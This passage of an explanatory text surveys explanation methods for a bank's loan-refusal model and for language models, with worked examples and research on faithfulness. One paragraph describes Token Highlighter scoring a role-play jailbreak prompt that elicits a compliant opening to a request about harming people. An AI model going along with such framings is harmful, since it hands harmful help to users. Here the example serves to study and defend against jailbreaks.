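Shapley values take a lot of computation, because the formula requires an expected score for each of the 8,388,608 subsets of the bank's 23 features. According to *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022), the exact calculation is NP-hard, so nobody knows an efficient way to do it for every model. Lundberg and Lee's general-purpose version, Kernel SHAP, therefore estimates the values from a sample of subsets. Quicker versions exist for particular kinds of model, such as those made of decision trees.

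To calculate the expected scores, the analyst has to fill in the "unknown" features with values from other applicants' files, because a model with 23 inputs won't run on three. Strictly, those applicants should match the homeowner on the known features, but few or none may do so. Analysts usually assume instead that features are independent and take values from anyone. This produces impossible files, such as one with more satisfactory accounts than accounts in total. Using only matching applicants can also mislead. If income and debt tend to rise together, learning someone's income changes our estimate of their debt, so income can be assigned a contribution to the score even if the model doesn't use income.

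The analyst also has to decide which applicants to use for comparison. If a model adds up weighted features and those features are independent, a feature's Shapley value is its weight multiplied by the difference between the applicant's value and the average. In IBM's tutorial for AI Explainability 360, the average risk score in the FICO files is 72. In a model that gives the risk score a positive weight, the homeowner's 65 would therefore count against them, but it would count in their favour if the comparison group averaged 60.

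American lenders face the same choice under Regulation B when they pick the main reasons for a refusal. The online textbook chapter *Explainable AI (XAI) in Credit Scoring* concludes that SHAP values can support a lawful refusal notice if the lender carefully defines the comparison group, sorts features into ranges that applicants can understand and documents the procedure.

### DeepLIFT

Changing one feature at a time can miss features that matter. Suppose a small network gives a risk rating of 1 to anyone with a missed payment or an overdrawn account, and 0 to everyone else. Our homeowner has both. Removing either one leaves the rating at 1, so a test that removes them one at a time scores both as irrelevant.

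*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, a method designed partly to deal with this problem. The user picks a reference input that represents a neutral or typical case. DeepLIFT runs the network on the reference and on the real file, and records the difference in each unit's output, or activation, between the two runs. It then works backwards from the final output and divides each difference among the inputs that produced it.

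The network in our example could consist of one hidden unit and one output. With $a$ for the missed payment and $b$ for the overdrawn account (1 if present, 0 if not), the hidden unit computes $1-a-b$ and replaces a negative result with zero. The output is 1 minus whatever the hidden unit passes on. Take a clean file as the reference:

1. On the clean file, the hidden unit receives 1 and passes on 1, so the rating is 0. On the homeowner's file, it receives −1 and passes on 0, so the rating is 1.
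2. The hidden unit's output fell by 1, which accounts for the whole rise in the rating.
3. What the unit received fell by 2, from 1 to −1. Its output fell by only half as much, so DeepLIFT multiplies every contribution that passes through the unit by one half.
4. The missed payment and the overdrawn account each lowered what the unit received by 1. Each therefore gets 0.5, and together they explain the full rise of 1.

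Shrikumar and colleagues call the ratio in the third step a multiplier. In a larger network, DeepLIFT multiplies the ratios along each path from a feature to the output and adds up the paths:

$$m_{\Delta x\,\Delta z}=\sum_j m_{\Delta x\,\Delta y_j}\;m_{\Delta y_j\,\Delta z}$$

Here $x$ is an input, $z$ is the output and the $y_j$ are the units between them. DeepLIFT requires only one pass backwards through the network, however many features there are, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP have to run the model again for every altered file. But DeepLIFT needs the network's weights, and it doesn't work on other kinds of model.

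The choice of reference matters a great deal. For handwritten digits, Shrikumar and colleagues used a blank image. For DNA, they got sensible results by using the average frequencies of the four letters, or by shuffling each sequence several times and averaging the results. In credit, a file full of zeros would not be neutral, because it would describe somebody with no accounts and a risk score of zero. A bank might instead use an average approved applicant, and the contributions would then explain how the homeowner differs from people who got the loan. *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight* (2023) identifies only two crucial settings, the reference and the rule for units that do more than add up their inputs. It also describes DeepSHAP, which approximates Shapley values by averaging DeepLIFT's results over several references.

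That rule can also distort the result. If a model outputs the smaller of two positive numbers, and the reference for both is zero, the rule gives all the credit to the smaller number, although the model had to compare both. Shrikumar and colleagues added an alternative rule, RevealCancel, for such cases.

DeepLIFT can distinguish between two networks that give the same answers, which a method that only submits files cannot do. Suppose one network computes $a-1-b$ and replaces a negative result with zero. A second computes $a-1$, replaces a negative result with zero, then subtracts $b$ and again replaces a negative result with zero. The two networks agree whenever neither input is negative, and both return 1 for $a=3$ and $b=1$. With zero as the reference for both inputs and the rule from the loan example, DeepLIFT gives $a$ and $b$ contributions of 1.5 and −0.5 in the first network, and 2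 and −1 in the second. Shapley values calculated with the same reference are 1.5 and −0.5 for both networks.

The difference comes from the order of the steps inside the networks, so DeepLIFT does capture something about how each network reached its result. But its output is a list of numbers for the input features, and a reader cannot reconstruct the steps from that list alone. The two lists might look contradictory to a borrower, since both networks would make the same decision about any given applicant.

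### Counterfactual and contrastive explanations

The homeowner can't learn directly from any of these numbers what would have led to an approval. A feature with a large contribution may be impossible to change, or changing it may not be enough. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposes telling people what change would have led to a different decision. In its example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and adds that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. Such statements are meant to help people understand a decision, contest it or get a different one in future, and the paper argues that none of these aims requires an account of the model's internal logic.

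To find a counterfactual, a computer keeps the model fixed and adjusts the file:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\max_{\lambda}\;\lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2+d(x,x')$$

Here $x$ is the real file, $x'$ is the altered one and $y'$ is the desired score. The first term penalises altered files that miss that score, and the computer raises $\lambda$ until the altered file's score is close enough to $y'$. The second term, $d$, is the distance between the two files, so the search favours small changes.

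"Small" needs a definition because a file mixes months, percentages and numbers of accounts. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the absolute change in each feature by that feature's typical spread across the data (its median absolute deviation) and adding up the results. Using absolute changes rather than their squares tends to leave most features unchanged, which shortens the explanation.

The researchers showed the effect of the definition on a network that predicts law students' first-year grades from race, college grade average and LSAT score. For each student, they searched for input values that would have produced exactly an average prediction. One student had a grade average of 3.7, an LSAT score of 48 and a prediction above the mean. With plain squared differences, the search returned an LSAT score of 45.9 and an impossible grade average of −1.6, because the grade scale is so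 short that even an absurd change counted as small. After they adjusted for each variable's spread, the search left the grade average at 3.7 and returned an LSAT score of 32.4.

For the Black students in the examples, the adjusted search also changed their race to white. This showed that the network's prediction depended on race, which many laws forbid as a basis for decisions. But Wachter and colleagues point out that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because it describes only one of the changes that would have altered the result. For the same reason, they recommend giving people several different counterfactuals.

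A closely related method is the Contrastive Explanations Method, which IBM's researchers used on the refused homeowner. *Explanations based on the Missing* (Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues, 2018) describes how it looks for a pertinent positive, a minimal part of the input that is enough on its own to produce the same decision, and a pertinent negative, something that must be absent for the decision to stand. The paper compares this to medical diagnosis, where cough, cold and fever fit both flu and pneumonia, but the absence of sputum and chills points to flu. For the homeowner, the pertinent negative consists of the missing points on the risk score, months of account age and satisfactory accounts.

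To find a pertinent negative, the method solves

$$\min_{\delta}\;c\,f^{\text{neg}}_{\kappa}(x_0,\delta)+\beta\|\delta\|_1+\|\delta\|_2^2+\gamma\|x_0+\delta-\mathrm{AE}(x_0+\delta)\|_2^2$$

where $x_0$ is the real file and $\delta$ is the change to it. The first term favours changes that reverse the decision, and $\kappa$ sets how clear the reversal should be. The next two terms keep the changes few and small. The last one uses an autoencoder ($\mathrm{AE}$), a network trained to compress typical inputs and rebuild them. An autoencoder tends to rebuild unusual inputs badly, so a large error suggests that the altered file is unrealistic. Dhurandhar and colleagues used this term only for handwritten digits, and left it out for company invoices and brain scans. In the loan case, a simple rule that nobody can have more satisfactory accounts than accounts would have excluded the impossible file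 that the method proposed.

As Arya and colleagues describe its output, the search for a pertinent negative considers only features that one could add or increase. But in the FICO data, risk rises with the share of the credit limit that an applicant has used, so lowering that share would be a useful change. The method can therefore identify more satisfactory accounts as a change that would help the homeowner, but not paying off a credit card.

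In their toolkit, Arya and colleagues class the method as one that generally needs access to the model's internals, although checking its answer does not require that access.

### Similar past cases

The loan officer may prefer similar past cases to numbers. IBM's toolkit finds them with ProtoDash, which Gurumoorthy, Dhurandhar and Cecchi (2017) developed to summarise a large dataset with a few weighted examples, called prototypes. To explain one decision, the toolkit searches only the training files with the same label as the applicant's, so it compares a refused homeowner with others rated "bad".

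The simplest approach would be to list the closest files, but they might all be nearly identical. ProtoDash also takes into account how much the chosen files resemble each other. It looks for a set of files and weights $w$, none of them negative, that maximises

$$l(w)=w^{T}\mu-\tfrac{1}{2}\,w^{T}Kw$$

For a single applicant, $\mu$ lists each candidate's similarity to the applicant, and $K$ contains the similarities between candidates. The first term favours candidates that resemble the applicant, and the second penalises choosing candidates that resemble each other.

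Suppose three past applicants, Ann, Ben and Cara, have similarities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.5 to the homeowner. ProtoDash picks Ann first and gives her file a weight of 0.8. Ben's file is almost a copy of Ann's, with a similarity of 0.9, but Cara's similarity to Ann is only 0.1. ProtoDash subtracts what Ann's file already covers from each remaining candidate's similarity to the homeowner. This leaves Ben with 0.7 − 0.8 × 0.9 = −0.02 and Cara with 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.42, so ProtoDash picks Cara next even though Ben is closer to the homeowner. It then recalculates the weights as 0.76 for Ann and 0.42 for Cara, and keeps adding prototypes until it has enough or another one would add too little.

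This shortcut saves a lot of computation. A slower version, ProtoGreedy, works out the best weights for every candidate before each choice, but Gurumoorthy and colleagues found the two methods' results practically indistinguishable.

The user chooses the number of prototypes and the measure of similarity. Arya and colleagues' toolkit also shows the officer which features make a prototype a good match. It scores a feature at 1 if the two files have the same value, and at about 0.37 if they differ by one standard deviation. These scores compare the two files and don't show which features the bank's model relied on. ProtoDash uses only the model's labels, so two models that agree on every applicant lead to the same prototypes. The officer would not find out from ProtoDash if the model had refused Ann and the homeowner for different reasons.

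### Which question does each method answer?

| Method | What it can tell the bank or the homeowner | Access required | Choices that affect the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | How the score depends on each feature near this file | Inputs and outputs | Width of the neighbourhood, substitute values, number of features |
| SHAP | How each feature contributes to the gap between an average score and this one | Inputs and outputs | Comparison group, treatment of related features |
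| DeepLIFT | How differences from a reference pass through the network to the output | The network's weights | Reference, rule for dividing contributions |
| Counterfactual and contrastive methods | A change that would reverse the decision | Outputs to check it, often internals to find it | Measure of distance, which features may change and in which direction |
| ProtoDash | Which similar applicants received the same label | Past files and labels | Measure of similarity, number of cases |

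None of these methods shows whether the refusal was correct. This is a problem for IBM's three-part scheme, which lists LIME under prediction accuracy. LIME's objective contains the bank's score for each altered file, the simple formula's score and a weight for closeness, but nothing about whether anyone repaid a loan. LIME would give the homeowner the same explanation whether or not they later paid on time.

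LIME compares its own formula's results with the model's, which measures only how well the formula imitates the model. If the model is wrong about an applicant, a perfect imitation will be wrong in the same way.

IBM's scheme can be read charitably, because an explanation can give an expert reason to doubt an accuracy figure. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it correctly classified 94 per cent of the messages held back from training. LIME showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting", which is unrelated to either subject. The word appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. A person could see from this that the classifier would do worse on messages from elsewhere. But the 94 per cent figure came from an ordinary accuracy test, and LIME gave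 a reason not to rely on it.

IBM's own researchers, Arya and colleagues, instead classify LIME as a local post hoc explanation based on features, along with SHAP and counterfactuals. Accuracy is not part of how that category is defined.

DeepLIFT fits IBM's heading of traceability better, since it follows contributions from unit to unit. However, IBM mistakenly says that DeepLIFT compares each neuron with its "reference neuron", as though there were a second neuron. Shrikumar and colleagues compare each neuron's activation with the same neuron's activation on the reference input. Counterfactuals and similar past cases have no obvious place in the scheme, although IBM's toolkit provides both. The nearest heading, decision understanding, covers only staff training.

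### Explaining a language model's answer by its prompt

Suppose the bank gives the homeowner's application letter and account history to a large language model and asks for a written recommendation. The input has no fixed list of features, and the output is text rather than a score. IBM's ICX360 (In-Context Explainability 360) toolkit, released in 2025, adapts the methods above to this situation.

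Its main attribution method is MExGen. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, built it from versions of LIME and SHAP. It divides the prompt into sentences, removes or replaces some of them, and measures how much the answer changes. For this it needs a number. If the model reveals its probabilities, MExGen calculates how likely the original answer remains after the prompt has changed:

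$$S(x;y^{o},f)=\frac{1}{\ell}\sum_{t=1}^{\ell}\log p\bigl(y^{o}_{t}\mid y^{o}_{<t},x;f\bigr)$$

A language model produces its answer one token at a time, each a word or piece of a word. The formula averages the logarithm of the probability of each of the $\ell$ tokens in the original answer $y^o$, given the altered prompt $x$ and the tokens before it. If deleting the sentence about a missed payment makes the recommendation to refuse much less likely, that sentence gets a high score.

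Many commercial models return only text. For these, MExGen has the model answer each altered prompt and measures how similar the new answer is to the original one. The user has to choose the similarity measure, and Monteiro Paes and colleagues found that different measures can rank the parts of a prompt differently. They also showed explanations to 88 machine-learning practitioners, and more of them thought that BERTScore, a text-similarity measure, explained the summaries better than the probability-based measure did. The researchers acknowledge that this is evidence of how people perceive the explanations, and not necessarily of how faithful the explanations are to the model.

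MExGen reduces the number of model calls by starting with large pieces of text and then splitting the most important ones into smaller pieces. Its version of LIME makes a limited number of altered prompts, for example ten for each piece of text, and changes only a few pieces at once. An application of 40 sentences with 20 words each would then take 400 calls. If the user splits the three most important sentences into words, the resulting 60 words and the 37 remaining sentences take another 970 calls. Starting with all 800 words would take 8,000. MExGen's version of SHAP reduces calls by testing each piece only in combination with its neighbours, so it could miss a link between the first page of an application and the last.

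*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026), a study separate from the toolkit's documentation, used MExGen in the same way on three models with roughly seven to eight billion parameters, from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families. Each model answered questions about a short passage. MExGen scored the sentences in the passage and then the words in the top-ranked sentence. The study compared such explanations with reasons the models wrote themselves.

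ICX360 also has a contrastive method called CELL. It replaces words in the prompt, using a second language model to fill the gaps, until the answer changes in a way the user has specified, such as contradicting the original. For the bank, it might show that replacing "two missed payments" with "no missed payments" changes the recommendation from refusal to approval. *CELL your Model* (2024) tested it on 500 prompts about moral questions and 500 news documents. The baseline was to ask a language model to rewrite the prompt with as few edits as possible.

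The toolkit's third method, Token Highlighter, requires access to the model's internals. It calculates how sensitive the probability of an answer is to each token in the prompt, whether or not the model gave that answer. Wei and colleagues show it on a prompt that describes the user as a warrior training recruits and asks how to teach them to physically harm attackers. They use an agreeable opening, "Sure, I'd like to help you with this," as the answer. The sentence that asks about physical harm scores 0.19, and the two sentences that describe the scenario score 0.15 and 0.14. A developer could use such scores to see which parts of a prompt push a model towards complying with a harmful request.

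All three methods score only pieces of the prompt, but a language model also draws on what it learned in training. If the bank's model advises against the loan because it learned that the homeowner's employer is in financial trouble, MExGen may correctly highlight the employer's name. The loan officer would still not know what the model associates with that name, or whether that association is accurate.

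## Do these explanations describe the model truthfully?

Researchers can't check LIME's or SHAP's explanation of a refusal against a known correct one, so they test explanations indirectly. Some researchers damage the model and see whether its explanations change. Others compare the explanations several methods give for one decision, or alter the features an explanation names and measure how the model's score changes.

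### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues ran the best-known of these tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They examined heat maps that shade each pixel of an image according to its supposed importance. They replaced the learned weights of trained image classifiers with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back. This erases what the network has learned, so a map that describes what it learned should change completely.

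Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM produced almost the same maps however much of the network the researchers scrambled. Plain gradients, which measure how sensitive the score is to each pixel, changed as they should. Integrated Gradients, which adds up such sensitivities along a path from a blank image to the real one, had mixed results. In its map of a bird, the outline remained visible after several rounds of scrambling, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, stopped resembling the original almost at once.

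Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels of the training images and trained new networks on them. These networks memorised more than 95 per cent of the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided BackProp still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a model or training data. An outline of the bird seems a sensible explanation for the answer "bird", so nobody would have found the fault just by looking at the maps.

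Later work found that Guided BackProp does not always fail the test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the images and the task. Guided BackProp passed when the images contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that DeepLIFT also responds to scrambled weights. The test is still in use, and *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies it to a new kind of image classifier.

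The test can detect a method that ignores the model, but passing it does not show that a method describes the model correctly. A method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would also pass, because its output would change whenever the weights did.

### When methods disagree

McGrath and Jonker, writing for IBM, say that explanations from different methods are hard to compare because there is a lack of standards. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues measured how much such explanations differ. They applied LIME, Kernel SHAP and four gradient-based methods to the same predictions, then compared each method's top features, their order and their signs.

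For a neural network trained on data about 4,937 criminal defendants, with seven features each, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of explanation methods sometimes ranked the features in roughly opposite orders. The methods generally disagreed more on 1,000 German loan applications with 20 features each. On news articles, most pairs gave the same rank to fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words. On images, LIME and Kernel SHAP agreed closely on which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two gradient-based methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001.

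Some of this disagreement is harmless, because two methods can give different answers that are both true. Suppose a model gives income a large weight and the homeowner's income is exactly average. A gradient ranks income near the top, because a change in income would move the score a lot. SHAP gives it zero, because an average income does not set the homeowner apart from other applicants. Krishna and colleagues' results fit this account. Methods that measure sensitivity agreed with one another, as did methods that measure contributions, but the two groups disagreed with each other.

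Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, and 21 said they had often seen explanations of the same prediction disagree. One described two explanations of a loan refusal. In one, a bankruptcy counted towards the refusal, and in the other it counted against it. When explanations conflict like this, the bank still has to decide what to tell the applicant.

The researchers then showed 25 people, some of them academics, pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. Participants chose Kernel SHAP in two-thirds of the cases where it was an option. They often justified their choices by a method's theory or publication date, or by which explanation matched their intuition. Relying on intuition favours plausible explanations over faithful ones. Fourteen participants said they encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had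 no way to resolve them and two measured faithfulness. The paper's headline finding that 86 per cent of practitioners have no principled method is therefore based on 12 of these 14 people.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different methods explain them the same way. The bank would then not have to choose between conflicting explanations, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about the model.

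### Measuring faithfulness

The two participants who measured faithfulness had to choose a measure, and the measures conflict as well. Let $s(x)$ be the model's score in favour of the decision, and $R$ the set of features that an explanation names. Two common measures are

$$\text{sufficiency}=s(x)-s(x^{R}),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=s(x)-s(x^{\setminus R})$$

where $x^{R}$ keeps only the named features and $x^{\setminus R}$ removes them. A good explanation should have a low value for sufficiency, because the named features alone should keep the score up. It should have a high value for comprehensiveness, because the score should fall without them.

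The small network rates anyone with a missed payment or an overdrawn account as 1. Suppose a homeowner has both, and an explanation names only the missed payment. If we keep the missed payment and remove the overdrawn account, the rating stays at 1, so sufficiency is 0, the ideal result. If we remove the missed payment instead, the overdrawn account keeps the rating at 1, so comprehensiveness is also 0, which is the worst result. The missed payment was enough for the bad rating but not necessary for it, and it is unclear from the explanation which of the two is meant.

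Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, add a third measure: how well the attributions predict changes in the score. They prove that any two of the three measures can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. In their view, the word "faithful" does not specify what an explanation claims, so a bank must decide that before choosing a measure.

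To remove a feature, a tester has to put something in its place, and *Back to the Baseline* (2025) shows that the ranking of attribution methods also depends heavily on the replacement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that one measure only checks whether the attributions add up to the change in the score. SHAP passes automatically because its attributions add up by design.

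Comparisons of explanation methods have not found one that is best overall. *AGOP-IxG* (2026) tested attribution methods on artificial data and two public datasets, one of them about credit, and no method was best throughout. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers directly altered 116 internal features of a language model (concepts represented inside the network) and compared the effects with SHAP's estimates. SHAP's estimates of importance had a correlation of 0.26 to 0.28 with the measured effects, but the correlation was close to zero for direction, meaning whether a feature pushed the output up or down. In the linear version of the experiment, the classifier's own weights did better on direction, with a correlation of 0.41.

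### What a zero can hide

In the loan example, SHAP gave income a contribution of zero even though income affected the score. A model that ignores income altogether can produce the same explanation:

| What is known | Expected score, model that uses income | Expected score, model that ignores income |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Income only | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Debt only | 0.30 | 0.20 |
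| Income and debt | 0.20 | 0.20 |

SHAP assigns 0 to income and −0.30 to debt in both cases, so a homeowner who sees only these numbers cannot tell which model the bank used.

These explanations also cannot show whether a higher income would help. Suppose a model uses only income, the homeowner earns £30,000, and the two people in the comparison group earn £20,000 and £40,000. One model scores these two people 0.40 and 0.60, another scores them 0.60 and 0.40, and both score the homeowner 0.50. Because the homeowner's score equals the group's average in each model, the explanation assigns income a contribution of zero in both, even though earning more would raise the homeowner's score in the first model and lower it in the second.

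Nonzero contributions have the same problem. Suppose the model in which more income helps gave the two comparison applicants scores of 0.70 and 0.90, but behaved the same around £30,000. The average would then be 0.80 and income's contribution would be −0.30, but a slightly higher income would still raise the homeowner's score.

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved a general version of this result. Whatever number a feature receives, some model gives it that number and behaves near the applicant's file in any way one cares to choose. The proof needs two assumptions:

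- **The data:** the feature can take a range of values around the applicant's own, and some of the comparison data lie outside the neighbourhood in question. In the example, £20,000 and £40,000 are well away from small changes around £30,000.
- **The model:** it comes from a family flexible enough to behave in one way near the applicant and bend in another direction elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition, but models that only add up weighted features do not.

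The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. Completeness is the adding-up property that Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. A method is linear if, for a model that adds a separate effect for each feature, each feature's number depends only on that feature's effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients meet both conditions. Their numbers depend on how the model treats people far from the applicant, because they must account for the whole gap between the applicant and the comparison group. The theorem does not apply to LIME and plain gradients, because their numbers need not add up to that gap.

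"No better than random guessing" has a precise meaning here. Someone looks at a feature's attribution and guesses whether the score rises or falls with income. Call the lowest chance of a correct guess, across all the models where it rises, the specificity, and the lowest chance across all those where it falls, the sensitivity. A person who tosses a coin has 0.5 for each. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that for any way of reading the attributions,

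$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

so the two can never add up to more than the coin-tosser's total of 1. The theorem does not accuse SHAP of calculating anything incorrectly. It shows that a person who knows only SHAP's numbers has no guarantee of predicting how the model will respond to a change.

Bilodeau and colleagues also tested real models, since a worst case over all possible models might not be typical of those that banks actually train. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one of credit applications. They then varied individual features by up to a tenth of their range and checked whether attributions predicted the effect. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost every experiment. Gradients and LIME did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method clearly beat chance on images.

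Researchers have made this mistaken inference in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of cancer trials in which researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that certain entry criteria had no effect on a trial's measure of patient survival.

A slower but reliable alternative is to change the feature and run the model again. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect over 90 per cent of the cases in which a model is sensitive to small changes in ten features, without false alarms, if the model's output cannot change too abruptly. LIME already uses 5,000 runs for some explanations. Knowing more about the model can also help. If the bank has built its model so that more income never lowers the score, the homeowner can rely on that without any attribution.

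### Acting on a counterfactual

A counterfactual records what the model returned for an altered file, so the theorem does not affect it. It is less certain as advice, because the homeowner has to change their real circumstances to match the altered file.

IBM's counterfactual for the homeowner changes features as if they were independent. It combines a higher risk score with an average account age of 66 months and 21 satisfactory accounts. The homeowner has 19 accounts, 17 of them satisfactory, with an average age of 52 months. If they open no new accounts, the average reaches 66 months in 14 months, but they need at least two more accounts to have 21. If they open four to add to their 17 satisfactory ones, the average drops to about 43 months and takes 23 months to reach 66. The risk score, which summarises credit history, would probably change too.

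Researchers at the US bank Wells Fargo have proposed a partial remedy for the refusal notices that Shanklin and colleagues analyse. The Wells Fargo procedure groups related features, so that several measures of credit history change together. It replaces each group's values with those of an approved applicant and calculates how much that group contributed to the refusal. The rest of the application stays fixed during each replacement, so the calculation leaves out links between groups.

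The homeowner also has to hope that the bank will still be using the same model in two years. Even retraining on the same data can change which features matter. *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) proves that when features are strongly related, no ranking of their importance can be faithful to each model, stable under retraining and free of ties. If income and the ratio of debt to income carry much the same information, one training run may produce a model that relies more on income, and the next may produce one that relies more on the ratio. A ranking that is faithful to each model would then reverse. The researchers found unstable rankings in 68 per cent of 77 public datasets.

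Their theorem shows that an explanation can be true of the current model but a poor guide to the next one. It concerns a feature's importance across all applicants, so it does not show that any particular homeowner's refusal letter would change. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 retrained models and reporting a tie where two features are interchangeable. This gives stable rankings, but a refused applicant would receive an explanation averaged over at least 25 models, only one of which made the decision.

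A model's owner can also influence what a post hoc explanation shows, so the applicant has reason to want someone independent to check it.

### Can an inaccurate explanation still be useful?

Some philosophers defend methods such as LIME by comparing them to idealised models in science. Physicists use the model of an ideal gas, whose molecules take up no space and do not attract each other. No such gas exists, but the model helps people understand why heating a sealed container raises the pressure. On this view, LIME's simple formula can also help people understand a complicated network, even though the formula computes something different and sometimes gives a different answer.

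The comparison with idealisations in physics is a good answer to Babic and Cohen's complaint that such explanations are insincere by design, since a simplification need not deceive. But physicists know when the ideal gas is a bad approximation, for instance at very high pressure. The rejected student in Babic and Cohen's example had no such warning and would have aimed for too low a grade. A bank that uses LIME could measure how well the formula matches its model for similar applicants, and withhold the explanation if the match is poor. The comparison helps SHAP less, because an idealisation should leave out only details that do not matter to the question. SHAP's totals can leave out how the score would respond to a change, which may be what the homeowner wants to know.

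Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that researchers should define the task first and then test whether a method performs it. For refusal notices, Shanklin and colleagues take the task from the law. American notices are supposed to discourage discrimination, which requires the bank to name the features that actually counted against the applicant. They are also supposed to help applicants correct errors and improve their chances, which requires some idea of what a change would achieve. An explanation might pass a test for one purpose and fail it for the other. Shanklin and colleagues found that the legal setting justifies some of the choices in the Wells Fargo procedure but does not settle others.

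Explanations are easier to justify as a way to find faults. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* treats them as signals to use alongside other checks. When LIME suggested that a classifier of religious messages relied on the word "Posting", its developers could delete the word and see whether the answers changed. If the lead had been false, they would have lost a little time, whereas a homeowner who receives a false reason usually has no access to the model and may spend months trying to fix the wrong thing.

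### Replacing explanation with verification

In a February 2026 position paper, *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues propose largely giving up on post hoc explanations for users and having experts test and certify a system's outputs instead. They compare this with acetaminophen, a painkiller that doctors prescribe because trials have shown it works, although nobody fully understands how. Their many co-authors include Amit Dhurandhar of IBM Research, the first author of the paper on the contrastive method that IBM used for the refused homeowner.

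One argument is that explanations describe the model and not the world. A loan model might use age only to correct for its effects on other features, even if age itself is unrelated to default. LIME could then list age as important. That explanation would be faithful, because the model does use age, but a loan officer might wrongly conclude that age makes people worse borrowers.

Afroogh and colleagues also argue that post hoc explanation is self-defeating because it explains a black box with a second, simpler model. They reason that if the second model captured the first completely, the first would never have been a black box. If it doesn't, people need a third model to explain how the first two are related, then a fourth, and so on. This does not follow, because people can use an incomplete model, like an incomplete map, without another one to explain it, as long as they know roughly how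 accurate it is. The argument also doesn't apply to counterfactuals that come from running the bank's own model, since these involve no second model.

There are better reasons for verification than this argument. Without an explanation, experts can verify a diagnosis with further tests, and a bank can compare its model's predictions with the repayment records of thousands of borrowers. But the bank has no repayment record for a homeowner it refused, and a certificate of the model's overall accuracy would not help the homeowner find an error in their credit file or satisfy laws that require the bank to give reasons.

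Afroogh and colleagues acknowledge that expert panels may be biased, slow the use of AI and be controlled by powerful interests. They would also keep LIME, SHAP and similar tools for developers who analyse and repair models. The bank could follow that advice and still run altered versions of the homeowner's file through its model to tell them what would have changed the decision.

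## Can a model be simple enough to need no separate explanation?

The bank would not need LIME or SHAP if people could follow its model's own steps. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, thinks that lenders, courts and hospitals should use such inherently interpretable models for high-stakes decisions. Rudin (2018) argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that a post hoc explanation must be wrong somewhere. If it matched the black box completely, the bank could discard the black box and use the explanation as its model. An explanation that agrees with the black box 90 per cent of the time is wrong for one applicant in ten, and that applicant has no way of knowing.

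An explanation that predicts the black box's answers almost perfectly may still use different features from the black box. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a formula that included race to COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin objects that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, so the formula could imitate COMPAS even if COMPAS depended on race only through those two factors. She would call such formulas "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations.

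Rudin's argument, like Babic and Cohen's objection, does not apply to counterfactuals that come from the black box itself. Rudin criticizes those because they don't help people combine a black box's score with facts the model wasn't given. COMPAS, for instance, does not factor in the seriousness of the current crime. Judges are supposed to account for it themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score leaves it out.

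### Many models with the same accuracy

The bank can follow Rudin's advice cheaply only if some simple model predicts about as well as the black box. Rudin's reason for expecting one is the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named in 2001 after the Japanese film *Rashomon*. Many different models often fit the same data about equally well, and researchers call the collection of these models the Rashomon set:

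$$R(\epsilon)=\{f\in\mathcal{F}: L(f)\le L(f^{*})+\epsilon\}$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is a family of models, $L$ is a model's error, $f^{*}$ is the best model in the family, and $\epsilon$ is the extra error we are willing to accept.

Suppose a bank has 1,000 past borrowers, 20 at each risk score from 50 to 99, and wants to refuse applicants who score at or below some cut-off. If every borrower with a score of 72 or less fell behind and everyone else paid, a cut-off of 72 classifies every borrower correctly. Moving it by one point misclassifies 20 people, or 2 per cent. If the bank accepts up to one percentage point of extra error, only 72 meets its limit.

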